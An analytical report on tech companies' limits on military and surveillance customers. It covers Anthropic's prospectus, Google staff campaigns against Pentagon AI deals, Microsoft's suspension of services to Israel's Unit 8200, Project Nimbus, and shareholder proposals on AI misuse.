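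The number is mixed evidence that Anthropic will accept lower revenue to enforce its rules. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might give up a noticeable part of its income, which a company selling shares would rather not say. But it also disclosed that it had collected around $2 billion from customers who were breaking its rules. It matters a great deal how much of that came in before Anthropic identified them, but the published accounts of the filing don't give a breakdown.

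Mowshowitz complains that in its prospectus, Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal business. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would fully carry out a proposal called Pacing the Frontier only if the rest of the industry did too. The complaint is fair about Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices, but harder to reconcile with the prospectus's risk warnings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and its admission that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

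That admission suggests a selfish reason for broad filters. Suppose they cost Anthropic 1% of third-quarter revenue, or $170 million. They would pay for themselves if they lowered the chance of a $100 billion loss that quarter by 0.17 percentage points. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus counts only harms that might cost shareholders money. The profit rule set out earlier leaves out the same harms. Only a restriction against a harm that would never hurt the company could show that Anthropic pays for safety beyond its own interest, and none of these three fits that description well.

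Future restrictions may cost Anthropic more. By November 2026 it had committed to $895.4 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and it must pay for much of the cloud computing whether or not customers use it. While computing is scarce, Anthropic can refuse one customer and sell the capacity to another. Once the new data centres open, refusing a customer may leave it paying for capacity that no one uses.

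## Google employees' campaigns against military work

Employees had a great deal of influence on Google's restrictions in 2018, but little visible influence on those at xAI, Character.AI and Anthropic. After thousands of staff protested, Google gave up a Pentagon contract and published a list of AI uses it would refuse. It deleted its pledges on weapons and surveillance from that list in February 2025. In April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", hours after more than 560 employees had asked it to refuse such work.

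### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to find and analyse objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software, which it said was for non-offensive uses and only flagged images for people to review. Many staff objected that better analysis of the footage would help the military decide whom to strike.

Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the project and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Alphabet had about 85,000 employees at the time, so nearly one in twenty signed. The signers asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project immediately and to adopt a policy that Google would never build "warfare technology". On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract,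 which expired in March 2019. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work.

Employees probably caused this decision. They had asked for it beforehand, and no law or court order compelled Google to stop. Gizmodo reported at the time that Greene told staff the backlash had been terrible for the company. Academics and journalists also criticised Google, though much of what they knew came from employees.

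Google gave up little immediate income, because the contract was worth only a few million dollars, but it may have given up much more in future sales. The Intercept published leaked emails in 2018 in which Google's sales staff expected military drone work to grow from $15 million to $250 million a year.

### What the AI Principles promised

Pichai published Google's AI Principles a week after Greene's announcement. The principles ruled out weapons and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone else do so. They also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai added that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

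The pledge was much narrower than the petition. A missile guidance system plainly counts as a weapon under the pledge, but software that sorts drone footage has several purposes, so Google could have argued that even Maven was allowed. The pledge would probably have barred Google from building a version of Gemini that picks targets. It would not clearly have stopped Google from selling ordinary Gemini to the Pentagon, because a general-purpose model has no principal purpose.

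The principles seemed to cost Google some business at first. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. But it also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it may have expected to lose anyway.

By December 2022 Google had returned to military contracting, with a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. It removed its weapons and surveillance pledges on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, co-wrote the announcement, which cited a global competition for leadership in AI. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*, a reprinted Financial Times report, gives his fuller explanation, which was that the world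 had changed since Google bought DeepMind in 2014, that several companies' advanced models were now widely available, and that American technology companies had a duty to help the country defend itself.

The availability argument is the familiar one that a rival will serve any customer you refuse. The duty argument doesn't depend on what rivals do, and it is a change of position. According to Hassabis, the 2014 sale agreement barred military and intelligence use of DeepMind's technology.

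Google replaced the two bans with a test of whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Google can still refuse a weapons contract under this test, but employees have no definite rule to hold it to. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. Ten months later Google supplied Gemini for GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform open to all three million defence personnel. The Alphabet Workers Union's elected board objected in its *AWU Statement on Google's Partnership with the U.S. Department of War* (2025), without visible effect.

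### The April 2026 letter and the agreement

GenAI.mil began with unclassified work, such as summarising meetings and preparing budgets. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Google were also negotiating over work on classified networks. On 27 April more than 560 employees sent Pichai an open letter asking him to refuse all classified work. About two-fifths of the signatories worked in Google's AI division and a similar share in its cloud business. More than 18 were principals, directors or vice-presidents, and roughly a third withheld their names.

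The employees asked Google to refuse classified work entirely because classified networks are "air-gapped", meaning that they have no connection to the public internet or to Google's own systems. Google therefore can't see what users on these networks ask Gemini or what they do with the answers. If a contract banned use in autonomous weapons, Google might never learn that the customer had broken the ban.

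Google signed the agreement the same day, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The letter is very unlikely to have shaped the terms, which were already close to final, although other employees had been raising the same objections since February. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan of Fortune that the letter later reached around 1,000 signatures (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

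Under the agreement, Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Lawyers who have examined this wording think it imposes no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Nolan that Google would also have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful.

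Bullock and another specialist, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, considered Google's terms weaker than those OpenAI had accepted two months earlier. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine its promises.

Google's leaders defended the work in an internal memo that said the company "proudly" works with the US military. The memo didn't explicitly acknowledge the new agreement, and the DeepMind researcher said many colleagues had never heard of it. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who signed the letter, told Bloomberg that Google had mainly responded to staff concerns by asking employees to trust leaders to sign good contracts.

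### Who should decide what is lawful

A serious argument for accepting such terms is that voters can remove a government, and courts and legislators can restrain it, but nobody elected Google's managers or the employees who signed the letter. If private suppliers could veto military operations, they would hold part of the state's power to wage war. The Pentagon made this argument during its dispute with Anthropic, saying that commercial companies shouldn't dictate how it uses their products in wartime or when preparing for war.

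The argument is also practical: a supplier can't judge an operation whose details are secret, and an officer who depends on a model needs to know that it won't refuse at a critical moment. The military has limits of its own, including the laws of war and a Pentagon directive that requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

Critics reply that the law has gaps where AI matters. American agencies can buy people's location and browsing data from commercial brokers, and AI can combine it into detailed profiles of millions of citizens. Legal experts told Nolan that this amounts to mass surveillance and is currently lawful. The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive, and government officials decide whether the government's own secret uses of AI are lawful.

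The democratic argument is strongest when a company tries to overrule a decision that legislators have made, and weaker when Congress has never considered the question. It also doesn't oblige anyone to sell, because a democratic government can still buy from another supplier, build its own model or pass a law if a company declines a contract. The argument therefore justifies Google in signing if it wants to, but doesn't show that refusing would have been undemocratic.

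### Alex Turner's account

The most detailed description of what happened inside Google is *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) by Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who spent months trying to stop the deal. It gives his view, and the executives he criticises might describe the same events differently.

Turner assumed that Google would ignore a petition or the loss of a hundred ordinary engineers. He thought the company depended on a few people it could hardly replace, above all Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner reasoned that a larger group of senior staff might be easier to break up, because Google could offer some of them retention bonuses and leave the rest unsure who was still committed.

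In late February he organised a private petition to Dean, which about 250 colleagues signed within a day or two. In March Dean and other Google staff signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The New York Times then reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because they remembered Maven, and that the brief had added to their concern. Some administration officials worried that the company might back out again.

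The campaign's clearest effect may have been to make Google look like a less reliable supplier, which gave the Pentagon a reason to hesitate even while Google's managers wanted the deal. This could also have backfired, since a company with that reputation may have to accept looser terms to reassure the customer. Turner doesn't claim to know whether it did.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal, partly because he expected Pichai to meet a vague demand with a vague promise. Its contract language ruled out untargeted profiling and targeting without human control, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-member body under the chief scientist, with two seats for the cloud business, would review contracts and could delay them by at most ten days. Management could overrule the body, but would have to disclose this to AI staff in a yearly report.

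Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March, but Dean didn't take up the suggestion that he lead the review body. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Their subordinates liked it but said an answer would take months. The senior staff never gave him an answer, and Google signed before the end of April, though Turner says senior managers had assured him throughout March that it wouldn't.

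Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to resign, but this is a guess. Dean may have threatened in private and failed, or judged that Google would sign regardless. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, in which case Dean would have had to persuade Google to give up the deal, a much bigger request than better wording.

Turner also mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. The company evidently still refuses some military projects when the use is obvious from the start. A contract that allows any lawful use gives reviewers much less to examine, because nobody has to say in advance what the model will be used for.

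### The union drive

In early May, DeepMind staff in London who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98% to seek recognition for their union. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, notes that only existing union members took part, so the result is weak evidence of what other staff think. Recognition would cover about 1,000 people. The members wanted Google to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds, and end the US and Israeli militaries' use of its AI. The union's wider campaign included plans for "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini.

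Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service. The company described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). None of the members' main demands concerned these subjects.

Under the British government's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, a union that wins recognition through the legal procedure may bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Google could agree to discuss military contracts as well, but a vote for recognition wouldn't force it to. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the union, reports that management is now making this argument to staff.

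A ballot of about 1,200 London staff had not yet taken place at the start of December 2026. Steinhorn describes a simple-majority rule, under which 301 votes would be enough if 600 people took part. Recognition might help staff to strike, but British law protects strikers only if their dispute is mainly about matters such as their terms of employment. A demand for the right to refuse certain projects fits that description better than a demand that Google cancel a contract.

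Google's British staff have also organised for reasons other than military work. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* describes an earlier recognition drive that grew out of the 2023 layoffs and complaints about pay. In November 2026 Google agreed to let recruiters from another union, Prospect, into its British offices. It did so after a new law gave unions a right of access (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*), so this wasn't a concession to the campaign.

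### Resignations from June to October

Turner left on 9 June (*I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*). He had no other job. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android, announced his resignation the same month and accused management of having lost its moral compass (Collins, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). By August, "multiple employees" had publicly said they resigned over the deal (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

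Dean left too. On 5 August he announced that he would start a company with three colleagues, and Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman. Turner praised Dean for honouring the 2018 pledge but acknowledged that nothing public connects the departure to the Pentagon. There were other reasons to leave, and Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) lists delayed models and earlier departures alongside the fight over defence contracts.

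Liguori resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had stopped working the day after news of the agreement, using sick leave and holiday. She objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She also published DeepMind's employment contract, which barred researchers for life from disparaging the company. Steinhorn reports that Google is now looking to amend that clause. This is the nearest thing to a concession since April, though it would affect what employees may say without placing new limits on the Pentagon.

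### Research on when technology workers win

Haydn Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, reviewed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers, including the one against Maven. Belfield analyzed them using existing theories of "epistemic communities" and of bargaining power. Epistemic communities are groups of experts who share values and beliefs about cause and effect, which helps them agree on what to demand. Workers' bargaining power depends on how hard they are to replace. Belfield concluded that AI workers had succeeded because they had a coherent culture and because employers were competing for scarce talent, and warned that both conditions could change.

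The paper explains Maven well, but it was partly designed to. A review of known campaigns can't easily show whether the features shared by the successful ones were also present in those that failed. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag and colleagues, 2022) covered a broader set of cases, classifying 150 documented collective actions before examining several successful ones in detail. Its sample still leaves out objections that staff raised privately and then dropped.

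For *It's about Power*, Widder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software workers and interviewed 21 about their own ethical concerns. Even relatively powerful engineers often felt unable to resolve these concerns, because they feared for their jobs or because their organisation rewarded other things. The participants weren't a random sample, so the study doesn't show how common this is.

*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2022) examined a decade of protests to see why workers believe they should have a say. One reason workers give is that they know the system and can spot harms that managers miss. Google's engineers could make this argument about Maven because some of them knew what the software was for, but they can't make it about a classified network, where they wouldn't see the harm.

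Opinion among AI researchers also depends heavily on the kind of military work. A 2021 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues found overwhelming opposition to work on lethal autonomous weapons but much less opposition to other military uses, such as logistics. Employees have a harder time organising against an agreement that covers both kinds of work in a single phrase than against a project to analyse drone video.

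### Why the second campaign failed

Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power. This is plausible for ordinary software engineers but less so for DeepMind staff. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and that its managers worry about people leaving, and several of its top researchers have moved to competitors. Talent was therefore still scarce, as Belfield's condition requires, among the people best placed to object. But scarcity gives workers leverage only if their employer believes they will leave over the issue in dispute, and few left over military work. A researcher who left for OpenAI or xAI would also have joined another company that had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

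Google had also made organising harder. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In 2024 Google dismissed dozens of staff after sit-ins over its cloud contract with Israel. These steps help explain why far fewer people signed in 2026. Even 1,000 signatures came to about 0.5% of Alphabet's workforce, a tenth of the share that signed in 2018. It is unclear whether Google would have listened if 4,000 people had signed.

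Google also had willing competitors in 2018, and Palantir took over Maven without much trouble, so the similar terms that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to matter less than they seem to. Rivals did affect the publicity around Google's deal. OpenAI had already drawn a lot of criticism for its own deal, and the DeepMind researcher thought Google was hoping that people had moved on.

Defence work had also become a bigger business, but the known sums are small for Google. If the four companies sharing the $9 billion cloud contract, which runs to 2028, received equal amounts, Google would earn about $400 million a year, or 0.1% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. Google's sales staff once expected drone work to bring in $250 million a year, nearly 0.2% of its 2018 revenue. The value of the classified agreement isn't public. Present income alone doesn't explain why Google refused to give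 way, but it may be looking further ahead, since the Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $54.6 billion for a single autonomous-warfare group.

Fear of the government better explains the timing. When Anthropic refused similar terms, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Google could lose more from a hostile government than it could earn from this contract. In an internal memo, Turner pointed to Google's many government contracts and its antitrust cases, and he notes that the Pentagon had set all its AI suppliers a deadline of 8 July. Google faced no comparable threat in 2018. But OpenAI faced the same government and apparently got firmer wording, so fear doesn't fully explain why Google's terms were so weak.

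The government's punishment of Anthropic doesn't explain Google's earlier steps, because Google had already rejoined the Pentagon's cloud programme, deleted its pledges and put Gemini on GenAI.mil. Its leaders' views had changed, or at least their willingness to act on them had. In 2018 employees were opposing a small contract that wasn't yet part of management's strategy. In 2026 they were asking management to abandon a policy it had spent more than three years building, and to refuse all classified work. Turner signed up to that last demand but thought it drew the line in the wrong place.

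## Cloud and AI services for the Israeli military

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some of the cloud and AI services it sold to the Israeli military, seven weeks after journalists reported that an intelligence unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Employees had been protesting against the company's military work for more than a year. Google and Amazon faced similar protests over Project Nimbus, their $1.2 billion contract with the Israeli government. According to leaked documents, that contract forbids the two companies to suspend service even if the government breaks their rules.

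### Unit 8200's archive of phone calls

A cloud provider rents out storage and computers in its data centres, charging for each terabyte stored and each hour of computing. It usually charges separately for AI services such as translation. As with billing by the token, it can charge for all of this without opening the customer's files.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and a Hebrew-language outlet published a joint investigation into Microsoft's work for Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's article, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and Microsoft engineers then helped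 build a separate, customised area for the unit in Azure, the company's cloud.

The unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. With Azure, the unit could store the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza, while several sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

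The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of it probably belonged to other units, since dozens of them buy Azure services. A later Guardian report, reprinted by the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, put the intercepted calls at up to 8,000 terabytes.

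In 2023 Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Storage alone would hardly bring in that much. At an illustrative price of $20 per terabyte per month, 11,500 terabytes would earn $2.8 million a year, and the tenfold growth that the unit's leaders hoped for would raise this to $28 million. So Microsoft was presumably counting on the unit to buy a lot of computing and AI services to process the recordings. Even $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year, would be less than 0.04% of Microsoft's annual revenue, but its managers also valued the partnership as publicity for Azure.

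Microsoft said it hadn't known the unit was storing civilians' calls, and that its work with the unit was about cybersecurity. One intelligence source found it hard to believe that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary hadn't guessed, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. After the article appeared, the army said Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data, but Microsoft's records soon contradicted this.

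### Why the first review found nothing

Microsoft (2025) had published in May the result of an earlier review. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

Microsoft warned that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. That doesn't explain why the review missed Unit 8200's archive, which was in Microsoft's own data centre. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), offers a better explanation, which is that the best-informed people told the reviewers less than others did. The review also focused on whether the technology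 had harmed people, so it might not have counted a large archive of recordings as evidence even if someone had mentioned it.

Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August, nine days after the Guardian's report, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff on 25 September that the reviewers had examined the company's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the ministry's files (Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft's records supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its privacy commitments.

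A provider that refuses to open customers' files will rarely discover this kind of breach by itself. But a customer such as a bank may not want its provider reading its files whenever a newspaper makes an allegation. Microsoft kept its promise of privacy, so it had to depend on outsiders to tell it when something was wrong.

### What Microsoft cut off and what it kept selling

Microsoft disabled some subscriptions held by one unit of the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith didn't name the unit or list the services, but the Guardian identified the unit as Unit 8200. Microsoft also let the ministry submit evidence that its use complied with the terms.

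Microsoft continued the rest of its business with the ministry. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the final report on the second review, says the company still provides the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services such as translation. The company also helps protect the Israeli government against cyberattacks.

The decision probably came too late to affect the archive. Unit 8200 seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article, and intelligence sources told the Guardian that it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the army answered the newspaper's questions about this. Microsoft had therefore already lost much of the storage income when it acted, so the decision cost it less than the 2023 forecast suggests, though the company hasn't published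 a figure. The ban did stop the unit from using the AI services that Microsoft disabled and from moving the recordings back to Microsoft's cloud.

### No Azure for Apartheid

The worker-led group No Azure for Apartheid wants Microsoft to end all ties with the Israeli military. By May 2024 it was protesting outside Build, the company's annual developer conference. In October 2024 Microsoft fired a worker who had helped organise an unauthorised headquarters vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza, according to *Microsoft Says It Provided AI to Israel for Gaza War*, a news report reposted by AURDIP.

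In 2025 protesters disrupted Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary event, and an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at its Build conference. In August workers, former employees and local activists set up an encampment at the company's Redmond headquarters. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reports that staff also occupied Smith's office. Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud* reports that Microsoft had fired five employees in connection with the protests by the time of the September decision.

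The campaign had some effect before the Guardian's investigation, since Microsoft gave employees' concerns as one reason for the first review. But that review cleared the company, and more than a year of protest had produced no new restrictions. The encampment and the occupation of Smith's office came after Microsoft had opened the second review, so they can't have caused it, though they may have made managers less willing to clear the company again. Smith announced the decision in an email to employees and acknowledged that many of them cared about the subject.

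Employees may have had more influence as sources than as protesters. The journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and people inside the company. No public evidence connects these sources with No Azure for Apartheid, and they may have had other motives.

The campaign asked Microsoft to drop the Israeli military as a customer, but Microsoft only disabled some services for one unit. A year after the encampment, organisers were still calling on the company to cut its ties with the military (KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026)).

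### Press, investors and European law

The press had the clearest influence on the decision. The second review specifically examined the Guardian's allegations, and Smith credited the newspaper's reporting. Microsoft's own dates and statements support the Guardian's claim that its reporting influenced the decision, though the newspaper has an interest in making that claim.

Sixty investors wrote to Microsoft in July 2025, after the first review. Together they held $80 million in shares, about 0.002% of the company, which was too little to move the share price by selling. They asked Microsoft to review how it monitors customers who misuse its AI, but didn't ask it to cut off Unit 8200. Their request was closer to the internal reforms Microsoft announced in 2026 than to the September decision.

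European law gave Microsoft another reason to act. IHRB reports that the company was alarmed because the servers' location exposed it to EU regulators. Microsoft hasn't given this reason in its public statements on the reviews. Still, the danger was foreseeable, because Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and had noted that the Netherlands was working on a similar law.

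Microsoft still faced legal risk after the archive was removed. On 7 December 2026, two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft servers that allegedly support Al Munasseq, an app Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work or medical care (Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*). The same day, a coalition of legal groups warned the company that its remaining contracts were probably contributing to violations of international law (Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services*, 2026).

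Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, which gave it the right to act. The rule did not stop the unit from filling its archive, because nobody with the power to enforce it had, or admitted having, evidence of a violation. Microsoft most likely made its September decision because the Guardian provided that evidence at a time when protests and European regulators made it risky to do nothing.

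### The end of Microsoft's inquiry

On 4 June 2026, Microsoft announced that the inquiry had ended. It said Covington's findings hadn't changed since September and promised stricter human rights checks before signing national security contracts. Employees can now report concerns about how customers use Microsoft's technology, anonymously if they wish. The company is also changing how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) singles out this change. An employee with such a clearance may learn what a customer is doing and be legally unable to tell headquarters.

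The Decoder objects that nobody examined the stored data and that Microsoft's report doesn't mention the departures of Alon Haimovich, who ran its Israeli subsidiary, and other senior staff there. IHRB links the departures to a visit by a global Microsoft team, which found that certain units had operated in ways that might have broken the company's code of ethics. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cites reports that Microsoft fired Haimovich. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) reports that the company appointed a successor in August.

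### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon signed the Nimbus contract in 2021 to provide cloud computing and AI to Israeli ministries, the military and security services for an initial seven years. The Guardian obtained a finalised version and reported on it with two partner outlets in 2025. The contract bars both companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaks their terms of service or they later change their policies. A company that imposed such restrictions would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties.

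Israeli officials wanted these terms partly because they worried that Google or Amazon might cut off service after a foreign court ruling, or because employees or shareholders demanded it. The contract also requires the companies to warn Israel secretly when a foreign authority takes Israeli data under a gag order. They do this by paying Israel a sum that matches the foreign country's telephone code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1).

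The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) cites Israeli government documents showing that "adjusted" terms, which remain confidential, replace the sellers' usual ones. The government may use any service in the catalogue. An Israeli analysis of the contract lists only three exceptions: Israel may not break its own law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. The copyright and resale limits protect commercial interests, and the Israeli government has considerable influence over Israeli law.

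| | Microsoft and the defence ministry | Project Nimbus |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Microsoft's standard terms | Adjusted, confidential terms |
| Surveillance of civilians | Mass surveillance forbidden | No known ban beyond Israeli law |
| Suspension by the seller | Microsoft used this power in 2025 | Forbidden, with financial penalties |

Google knew that the contract would give it little control. In December 2020 one of its lawyers warned executives that the contract would be non-negotiable and would favour the government. The Intercept later described an internal Google report from January 2021 that predicted "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the services. Israel could also extend the contract to as long as 23 years, with little opportunity for Google to leave. A consultancy hired by Google advised it to withhold AI tools from the Israeli military, but the tools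 were available to the defence ministry by 2022.

Google says that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus, and that the contract isn't aimed at sensitive or classified military work. The first claim may be partly true, since Israel did agree to the acceptable use policy, but the terms may restrict little. A second internal report treated the policy mainly as a ban on things like computer viruses and sexual images, and noted that any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in the government's favour. As for the second claim, the reports describe unclassified work for the defence ministry and the security agency Shin Bet, with classified work under a separate contract.

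Google declined to comment on which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Amazon said it doesn't discuss customers without their consent and doesn't have "visibility into their workloads". Both companies denied evading legal orders, and Israel's Finance Ministry rejected as baseless the suggestion that it made the companies break the law. In 2021, a lawyer at the ministry told reporters that under the tender the companies could never terminate service.

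### No Tech for Apartheid

No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign of Google and Amazon workers and outside activists, wants both companies to cancel Nimbus. On 16 April 2024 its supporters held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and California, and police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and about 20 more within a week. Google said the fired employees had disrupted colleagues' work, while the campaign said some had only been nearby.

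Google kept the contract. That October, an employee asked its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, how it ensured that Nimbus complied with its AI principles, which then still ruled out certain weapons and surveillance work. Walker reassured staff that the contract was subject to Google's usual policies. If the Israeli documents are accurate, Google had largely signed away its power to enforce them.

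The Nimbus contract only partly explains why the protests failed. Google's leaders also wanted the business, and they refused staff demands over the Pentagon's use of Gemini, where the Nimbus contract didn't constrain them. But the contract did rule out the sort of compromise Microsoft made when it enforced an existing rule against one unit and kept the rest of the customer's business. Google would have to break its contract to do the same, so even managers who sympathised with the protesters would have had little to offer them.

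### The price of keeping a right to suspend

Microsoft may have lost a much bigger sale because it was able to suspend services to Unit 8200. The Wire's article reports that Google and Amazon won Nimbus over Microsoft partly because they accepted Israel's conditions. If the two companies split the $1.2 billion equally over seven years, each would receive about $86 million a year. Google also expected further business, estimating that a data centre built for Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to banks and other companies.

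A provider that insists on the right to suspend service can therefore lose revenue before anyone has misused its product. If it gives up that right, restricting the service later brings contract penalties on top of the usual costs. It could still switch off the service, but the harm it expected to avoid would have to be large enough to justify the lawsuit. And if the terms allow almost any use, the provider may have no breach to cite.

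The right to suspend is also of limited use without a way to investigate, and Nimbus restricts investigations too. Google planned a team of Israeli employees with security clearances who could receive information from Israel but weren't allowed to share it with the rest of the company. The team could then know about a misuse while the managers responsible for Google's policies did not.

Reports from November 2026 suggest that knowing about a risky use isn't enough to make a provider restrict it. The Guardian obtained documents showing that the Israeli army had moved 3.5 million photos to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians with facial recognition, according to Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026). Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026), citing the same investigation, reports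 that the army had told Amazon about this use. That is in tension with Amazon's earlier statement that it can't see its customers' workloads. If the Nimbus terms cover those photos, Amazon would risk the penalties by suspending the service, regardless of what it knew.

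## Shareholder proposals on AI misuse at Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft

Shareholders of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have rejected every proposal since 2019 that asked the companies to examine or limit what customers do with their AI. In June 2020, Amazon nevertheless stopped American police from using its facial recognition software, a year after a proposed ban on government sales had won only 2.4% of the vote. At Microsoft, about a quarter of the votes in December 2025 were for a review of how the company prevents misuse by customers. US regulators have since proposed abolishing the rule that requires companies to put such proposals on the ballot.

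### How a proposal reaches a vote

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, makes listed companies include qualifying shareholder proposals in the papers they send out before the annual meeting. The SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020) requires a filer to have held at least $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. Shareholders can't pool their shares to reach a threshold, and nobody can file more than one proposal per meeting. Filers must also offer to meet the company within 30 days of filing. Some then withdraw their proposals because the company agrees to part of the request.

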